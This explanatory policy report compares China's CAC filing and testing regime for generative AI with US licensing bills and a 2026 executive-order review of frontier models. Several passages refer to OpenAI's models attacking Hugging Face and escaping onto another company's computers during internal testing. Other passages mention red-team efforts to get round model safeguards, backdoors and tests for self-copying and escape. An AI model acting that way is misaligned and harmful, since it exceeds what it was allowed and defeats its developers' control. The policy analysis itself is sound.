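The rules exempt organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can therefore run a chatbot for its own staff, and a laboratory can train a model of any size, without filing. The exemption also covers internal testing, the stage at which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The rules probably wouldn't cover a program that scores job applications inside a company, but they would cover a careers chatbot open to anyone. If a foreign service breaks the rules,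 the CAC can have it blocked.

### From application to filing number

Suppose a company has trained its own model and wants to launch a careers chatbot. The process usually has five steps:

1. The company files its algorithm online, with its business licence, the identity of the person responsible, a security self-assessment and details of the product, such as its monthly users and its protections for minors.
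2. It prepares a second, more demanding filing for the model. This includes another security report, the user agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office of the CAC test accounts. If officials dislike the chatbot's answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
4. The provincial office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.
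5. The CAC issues a number and adds the chatbot to its public list. The company must display the model's name and number in the product.

Much of what outsiders know about the second and third steps comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk. In 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The lawyers described the first filing as largely a formality and the second as much harder. They disagreed about whether provincial offices run tests themselves, and some said the CAC hires outside agencies to run them.

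The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026) gives a rough estimate of three to six months for a full filing, similar to the time the FDA takes to clear a moderate-risk medical device. Baidu, one of the first companies to go through the process, unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August, two weeks after the rules took effect.

Companies that build on someone else's filed model can use an easier process called registration. If the careers chatbot only sends questions to a filed model through an API, its maker registers with the provincial office and doesn't need the central CAC's approval. The maker needs a full filing if it fine-tunes the model or runs an open-source model itself, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide by a firm that sells compliance help. Registration saves officials from testing the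 same model hundreds of times and gives small companies a reason to rent a filed model from a larger company.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)*. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) give earlier totals.

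| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The separate list of algorithms from the first step is much longer. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries in November 2025, including recommendation systems such as those that choose videos for a feed.

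### Registration on paper, approval in practice

The legal text describes a registration. Article 17 refers companies to a procedure the CAC created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. Under those rules, a company files within ten working days of launching its service, and officials have 30 working days to issue a number if the documents are complete. Chinese law also bars ministries from creating a licence through their own rules, which may be one reason they call this a filing.

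Scholars disagree about whether the filing procedure has become a form of licensing. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices and do not need a licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that regulators treat the process more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied that a model is safe.

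The evidence favours Sheehan's description of the full filing over Zhang's. The lawyers' accounts of repeated testing fit it, and Pi and colleagues, who studied the official documents and the published entries, classify the system as "pre-market approval". They found that a company that doesn't complete the filing may be unable to launch, or may face fines or the removal of its product. Some app stores refuse to list an AI app without a number. Pi and colleagues also note that the face-to-face consultations and tests have no explicit basis in law. The full filing is therefore a form of de facto licensing, while Zhang's description fits the lighter registration better.

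According to one of the lawyers, officials don't formally refuse anyone. A company that doesn't satisfy them changes its model and tries again, as many times as necessary. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up or whether officials kept out safe products. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 per cent of the country's 305 models had completed a filing. Research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have planned to release them, so this figure isn't a pass rate.

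### The national standard

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how a company should test its service. It is formally a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for filings. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography
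- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by sex, age or ethnicity
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
- two kinds of error, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, in sensitive services such as medical advice

The company writes its own questions, draws a random sample and checks the model's answers.

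| What the company tests | Minimum number of questions written | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. The test questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The chatbot therefore has to discuss these subjects, and any prohibited content in its answers counts against it in the first test.

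The company must also check its training data. It may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96 per cent of 4,000 randomly chosen items must pass a manual check. The keyword list used for filtering must have at least 10,000 entries, and the company must update it weekly.

The 90 per cent mark applies to all the risks together, so a model can pass despite a serious weakness in one of them. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each kind of discrimination. If a company writes 2,000 questions and 50 concern age discrimination, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those. The model could give a bad answer to all 25 and still score 97.5 per cent. Officials might notice this in their own tests, but they don't publish their questions.

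Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and under the standard they should repeat their own assessment after an important update. Few updates seem to go back to the central CAC, since its announcement for September and October 2026 lists only one changed filing. DeepSeek first appeared on the list of algorithms in June 2024, seven months before it released the R1 model that made it famous, so that first filing can't have been a review of R1. As with California's driverless cars, a company can keep changing the software after officials have accepted the service.

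### Safety risks beyond prohibited content

The filing was designed mainly to control information. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls this the government's top priority and says companies have lighter duties before release for other risks. None of the standard's 31 risks specifically covers helping someone make a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A question about weapons could fall under national security or "other" prohibited content, but a company can pass without measuring how much its model would help an attacker.

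The authorities have since added some rules on other dangers. Under the 2025 standard, companies should look for security flaws in their code and for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes guidelines, updated in September 2025, under which providers should prepare for emergencies, watch for them and respond quickly. It also notes that the October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions monitoring and assessing AI risks. Neither the guidelines nor the revised law requires models to pass a test of dangerous capabilities before release.

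### Model weights

The 2023 rules don't mention publishing model weights. They apply to whoever uses generative AI "to provide services to the public", whether through an API or "other means". A developer that only uploads weights isn't generating anything for users, so the more natural reading is that publishing them does not require a filing. This fits AppInChina's advice that the company running an open-source model as a service has to file.

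The opposite reading is possible, because "other means" is vague and Pi and colleagues describe the model filing as covering models offered to outside developers as well as to the public. Developers may also face indirect pressure to file, because the rules require services to use foundation models from "lawful sources", and *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) suggests that a filing might be what makes a source lawful.

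If publishing model weights is exempt, the filing requirement controls which models people in China can use but has little effect on who can get them elsewhere. Companies abroad can download Chinese weights and run them without filing.

### Effects on innovation

Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models under this system. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Ernie Bot among the services filed by March 2025. ITHome's *NDRC to Speed Up the AI Law* (2026) reports a government spokesman's statement in July that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had released models with around a trillion parameters in the first half of 2026. This record makes it hard to argue that any form of prior approval stops innovation.

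The evidence doesn't rule out that the approval requirement holds companies back. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad first while they wait for approval, or sell to businesses to avoid the stricter checks on public products. Nobody knows how many more services China would have without the rule. The requirement doesn't cover research or training, and probably doesn't cover the release of weights, so it barely affects the work of developing a strong model. Requiring a licence before training, or a long test for catastrophic risks, could slow developers much more.

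The regulator has also tried to reduce the burden. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications. That August, the agency's head promised to simplify filing and cut companies' costs. Some local governments pay companies that complete the process. Pi and colleagues cite Shenzhen, which offers up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) per registered algorithm.

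Many products still avoid the system or break its rules. *AI Monthly* (2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. That is over six times the number of services and applications on its two lists, either then or since. Some of the products may have been tiny or broken rules unrelated to filing, but the number suggests that checks before launch miss a large part of the market.

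### Censorship and favouritism

Critics object to the purpose of the tests. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, argues that the government increasingly builds political requirements into the design of AI systems. The standard supports this argument, since it requires companies to write at least 50 test questions for each kind of content that violates "socialist core values", but only 20 for invasion of privacy. Companies must also filter content that violates these values out of the training data, which can limit the information a model learns as well as the answers it gives.

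Officials could use the same test accounts to check whether a model helps with cyberattacks, so an approval procedure doesn't have to serve censorship. But the Chinese case shows how easily a government can use control over release to control speech, especially when it doesn't publish its test questions or the reasons for its decisions.

The evidence that filing rewards companies close to the state is weaker. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard that they and their competitors have to meet, but companies also help write technical standards in Europe. Because the testing is secret, officials could favour a company, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

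Small companies get through at least the first stage, the algorithm filing. Of the 3,787 organisations on the list of algorithms, 76 per cent have a single entry, and the five with the most entries account for less than 2 per cent of the total. These figures don't cover the harder filing, so they can't show whether small companies struggle with it. Foreign brands can also complete a filing. Yicai (2026) reported in November that Apple Intelligence, already available in China, had completed one for tablets and laptops.

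### Plans for a national AI law

China has no general AI law, and the filing requirement still rests on ministry rules labelled "interim". On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reports that the government also plans laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

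Standards for the whole life cycle could cover training and internal testing, which the filing requirement leaves out. A national law could also give the CAC's tests the legal basis they lack, with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The announcement did not commit the government to any of these changes.

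## Proposals to license frontier models

No American statute requires developers to get government approval before releasing a frontier model, whereas China in practice requires it for public chatbots. Proposals for an American licence began in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. Most of the bills that followed in Congress would require government testing or let officials stop a release, but would not make every developer wait for approval.

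### From Senate testimony to two-stage approval

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the United States needed a licensing regime for large models. He wanted the government to be able to stop developers from freely sharing the most capable models and to demand guarantees of security before deployment. A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also called for independent audits and for tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape.

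The leaders of the Judiciary subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage risks and data, and report incidents. The framework was a short outline and set no level of danger at which the body should refuse a licence.

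Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing firms, whereas *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, distinguishes a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. Officials deciding on deployment can examine a finished model, but by then thieves may have stolen its weights, or it may have caused harm inside the company. A development licence covers those dangers but slows research, much of which is harmless. Anderljung and colleagues present licensing as an option for governments to explore, alongside safety standards and reporting duties.

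Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring both licences, but only for the largest projects. A developer would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and officials would keep monitoring the model after release. Salvador lists the main obstacles: developers might release models without permission, and regulators would have to define when a model is ready, get reliable results from experiments, avoid putting safe models through the full process and limit the administrative burden.

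A licence to develop models could also have set conditions for the internal tests during which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, if officials had known which conditions would contain the models.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025 with U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for commercial use, including anyone who takes steps to start the training run. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

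A company about to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, would have to join an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which the Department of Energy would set up within 90 days of the law's enactment. On request, the company would give the department the model's code, training data, weights and design details. The department would offer classified tests, including attempts by expert "red teams" to get round the model's safeguards, and would give the company a formal report on the risks the tests revealed.

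The company could not deploy the model unless it met these duties. Deployment includes selling access and publishing the weights, but not use by the company's own staff. Breaking the rules would cost at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls the obligations "unusually muscular".

The bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to block a release. A company that supplied all the required information could release a model that failed every test. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concludes that the bill doesn't let the department regulate developers, but that compulsory disclosure backed by fines makes it a de facto regulatory scheme that would grow into an active one.

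The bill's wording would allow that growth. It doesn't define "participate" and sets no deadline for the department to finish. An official who distrusted a model could keep asking for more material, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, and the company would risk the daily fine if it released the model before answering. The company might argue, however, that it had complied as soon as it answered the first request.

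The tests would also be broad. Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) presents the programme as a way to track risks to national security, civil liberties and labour protections. The bill's definition of "loss of control" includes any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that gives a long answer when asked for a short one. The bill provides no new money for this work.

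The bill treats licensing only as something to study. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements and certification procedures based on its test results. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

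### Vetoes, reviews and shutdown orders

An earlier bill came closer to requiring approval before release. Senator Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), two weeks before that Congress ended. A new office in the Department of Commerce would design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The developer would run the test itself and submit the results with a notice that it intended to deploy the model. The office could then open a review and would have to finish it within 90 days.

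The test would measure the danger a model adds. The office would first establish what a person could do without the model. If volunteers with textbooks and a search engine completed 30 per cent of the steps in a simulated attack, and volunteers with the model completed 45 per cent, the model would have added 15 percentage points. The office would decide how much added danger was acceptable, and could prohibit deployment if the developer's safeguards were insufficient. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

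If the office did nothing, the developer could release the model. The bill doesn't expressly require developers to wait during a review, although Commerce could set timelines by regulation. The bill therefore resembles the American drug law of 1938, under which a company could sell a new drug if officials did not object in time.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would leave release to the developer and deal with what happens afterwards. Companies would have to be able to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If officials did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company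 could also go to a federal appeals court.

| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | AI Kill Switch Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, and either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology or cyber | More than 10²⁶ operations | Computing worth over $100 million, and at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the system |
| Duty before release | Run the official test and report the results | Join the testing programme and supply what it requests | None beyond having the means to shut the model down |
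| Power to stop a model | Commerce may prohibit release after a review | None if the developer complies | Homeland Security may order limits or a shutdown after an incident |
| Fine per day | Up to $1 million | At least $1 million | Up to $2 million, or $20 million for defying an order |
| Prison | Up to 10 years for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | None | None |

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, links the shutdown bill to the Hugging Face attack. But under the bill, only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" count, and OpenAI's models were in a test when they escaped. The government could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the models reached another company's computers. A sentence in the bill could settle whether such incidents count.

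In September 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency full access to the most powerful models before release, so the agency could check whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This would be vetting, and would become licensing only if developers also had to wait for the agency to clear the model. In June Gottheimer had complained that President Trump's order on frontier models "lacks real teeth" because it was voluntary (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

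At the same time, Senate leaders were discussing a stronger power. A draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would let the government block the release of some models, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Developers would have a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to do so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws.

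### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

None of these proposals is likely to pass in its present form. S. 5616 lapsed in January 2025, and Romney retired the same day. S. 2938 has not moved since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists that bill as still in committee. Lieu wanted to pass it by the end of 2026, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

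Democrats will control the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the party at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is the natural candidate to lead the committee. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) sets out six principles for legislation. According to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026), they include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing.

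Democrats still can't pass a licensing law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. President Trump, whose own order rules out mandatory licensing, could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans, including Hawley, Moran and Lawler, favour mandatory rules. Compulsory testing with a limited power to block a model therefore has a better chance than full licensing of becoming law before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

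### The argument for licensing

The argument has four premises:

1. Some harms from frontier models cannot be undone.
2. The developer does not bear the whole cost of those harms.
3. Examiners can detect the danger before release.
4. A regulator can act on what they find, and so prevent the harm.

If all four are true, officials should decide before release whether to allow a model, because penalties afterwards come too late and are too small. If the harm is reversible, a recall may be enough, as it often is for cars. If developers would pay for all the damage, they would have good reason to test their models even if no licence were required.

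The claim about irreversible harm is the easiest to defend. Nobody can recall an engineered disease once it has spread, or a model's weights once others have copied them. Most harms from AI are less permanent, so this claim supports licensing only a small class of models.

Limited liability supports the claim about cost. Suppose a release has a one-in-500 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $200 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $400 million. It would have no financial reason to buy a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $2 billion of expected damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but insurers would struggle to price or cover such a loss.

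### Recognising a dangerous model

The claims about detection and control are more doubtful. Guha and colleagues argue that a licensing body would need criteria on which experts do not agree and expertise that the government mostly lacks. They add that the goals of AI regulation, such as safety, fairness, accuracy and privacy, can conflict. If a licence is meant to guarantee all of them, officials have no way to choose between them when they do.

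The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to plans for a federal framework. It finds that the evaluation methods, the measures of loss of control and the certified assessors did not yet exist and would take years to build. Congress could cancel state laws at once and then wait years for the federal tests meant to replace them.

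In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that danger is a property of a model. They use the example of a phishing email, which can look just like an ordinary message from a company's staff. The harm depends on who sends it and what link they attach, information that neither the model nor someone examining only the model has. This argument is convincing for fraud and disinformation, but less so for step-by-step help with making a pathogen, which few people need for honest work. Officials could reasonably require models to refuse such help.

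Supporters can answer that requiring approval would lead to the development of the tests it needs. American drug companies had little reason to run well-controlled trials until a 1962 law required them. S. 2938 follows a slower version of this approach, in which the government would collect several months of test results before recommending a standard. The Department of Energy is a reasonable place to start, because its laboratories have the supercomputers and the secret knowledge of nuclear weapons that such tests require. But a licensing body that opened before the tests were reliable would wrongly approve or refuse many models, and official approval might make the public trust a dangerous model more. The strength of the case for licensing therefore depends heavily on how reliable the tests are now.

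The proposed resources are small. S. 5616 authorised $50 million for its office and allowed the office to hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. NuScale spent ten times that amount on its application for one reactor design.

### Protection for established companies

Altman's testimony made many people suspicious, because a market leader can benefit from a rule that keeps competitors out. The costs and delays of a licence would probably hurt small firms most, as they do in medical device approval.

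A high threshold limits this effect. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that can spend this much on one training run can probably afford a few million dollars for a license application. But computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Congress would have to raise the threshold to exempt them, even though their models might be as dangerous as those Congress originally meant to cover.

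In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that market concentration is itself a safety problem. If a licence leaves only a few developers, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and one flaw will affect them all. Many competing models would fail in different ways. This objection is weaker against a licence that most serious applicants eventually obtain than against one that keeps firms out permanently.

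Established companies don't consistently support licensing. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI may have concluded that licensing would hurt it more than its rivals, or may have adapted to a new administration. Either way, its support in 2023 is poor evidence that licensing mainly serves the largest firms.

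### Prior restraint and the First Amendment

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, rules requiring people to get official permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system. It held that a censor must decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and that the applicant must get a prompt decision from a court.

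Software can count as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence to publish an encryption program's source code, partly because officials had no firm deadlines and almost unlimited discretion. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling, so the decision is not binding. A developer who wanted to publish model weights would still rely on the same reasoning.

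Model weights differ from source code because nobody can read them. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Models* (2024) that most weights work as tools and do not express their maker's ideas. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's answers are not the developer's speech either, because the developer doesn't choose or intend any particular answer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling on a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Other judges may disagree, since users also have a right to receive information.

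A narrow licence would probably survive a court challenge even if the First Amendment applied. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States, because the law served national security and did not target particular opinions. Testing whether a model helps people make nerve gas has a similar justification, but a test like China's, which grades answers on their political content, would almost certainly fail.

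The procedures in the bills matter for the same reason. S. 5616 lets officials consider only five kinds of risk and gives them 90 days, but it sends appeals to the Secretary of Commerce. It should have included a quick route to court, as the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft does. S. 2938 is more exposed because it sets no deadline and no limit on officials' requests.

### Models published abroad

A licence binds companies that the licensing government can punish. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive.

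In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

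S. 2938 would do little about models whose weights are released abroad. A developer in Beijing that uploads its weights might break the law, but the United States could not easily collect the fine. An American firm that runs an unchanged copy doesn't clearly count as a developer. A firm that substantially modifies the model does count, but the Department of Energy could demand training data that the firm has never had.

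Many foreign models would also fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the bill's limit. Later models have used more operations, but a threshold based on operations favours developers who need fewer.

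This kind of licensing law could be worse than none. American developers of open-weight models would face tests and delays that their Chinese rivals avoided, and more firms might turn to the Chinese models. The House chairs recommended building up American open models, which such a law would make harder.

### Import rules and control of computing power

Supporters of licensing reply that a government can regulate imports too. Foreign car makers must meet American safety standards to sell in the United States, and Congress could likewise forbid companies to host, sell or use an unlicensed model there. The House chairs proposed a limited version that would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Mills reports that Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese open-weight models.

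Such rules would work against only some dangers. A bank or a power company would probably obey a ban because it has auditors, contracts and a reputation, and the ban would protect it from hidden flaws in the model. A terrorist who wanted help with a weapon would download the weights from a foreign site, so a licence can only delay access. If an open model matches an American one after nine months, refusing to release the American model gives governments nine months to prepare, for example by vaccinating people or repairing software.

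Controlling computing power could lengthen the delay, because the controls apply before a model exists. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and which are hard to hide. S. 5616 would have required owners to report any data centre able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a centre could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed. The bill would also have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud services to identify their foreign customers.

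Export controls limit the sale of these chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent them from an American cloud provider. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from the office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, presents the Cloud Security Act as a way to close this gap. The government has also weakened its own controls. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

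Narayanan and Kapoor object that better methods will eventually defeat these controls, and that tracking every powerful computer would require intrusive surveillance. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years. Regulators would then have to watch many more clusters, some only an eighth of the size. An agreement between the United States and China to license the same kinds of model would avoid much of this problem, but neither government has proposed one.

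## The United States federal review of new models in 2026

Congress has not passed a licensing law, but in 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing frontier models before release through a process it calls voluntary. Ten days after President Trump signed the order creating the process, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two new Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model at officials' request.

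### From Mythos to the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release to everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Attackers can use such vulnerabilities to break into systems, so Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and agencies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems first.

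Trump cancelled President Biden's reporting rules for large models on his first day in office. By early May 2026, his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR compared that draft with the version Trump signed on 2 June. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before other selected partners received it. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. Little else of substance changed. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

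### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the review. According to the text in the Federal Register, it has five parts:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
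2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

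The partners get the model after the officials' 30-day period and before the public does, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners' period lasts. Public release can therefore take longer than the 30 days that press accounts often describe. If officials used their full 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would wait more than six weeks.

The clause that rules out mandatory licensing is also narrow, because it states only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licence. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including export controls. It also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't use the order to sue if officials took 40 days.

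The Congressional Research Service identifies some practical weaknesses. Major developers could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too little time to find a danger. The order provides no new money. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details of several companies' best models, which would make those systems a target for spies and thieves.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. The order was a week old, and the review it called for did not yet exist. But the American government had already helped to test Fable's safeguards, along with Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. Together they spent thousands of hours testing, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*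 (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring foreign nationals from using either model, effective immediately. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. The export restriction thus led to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people, including Americans, whom the directive did not mention.

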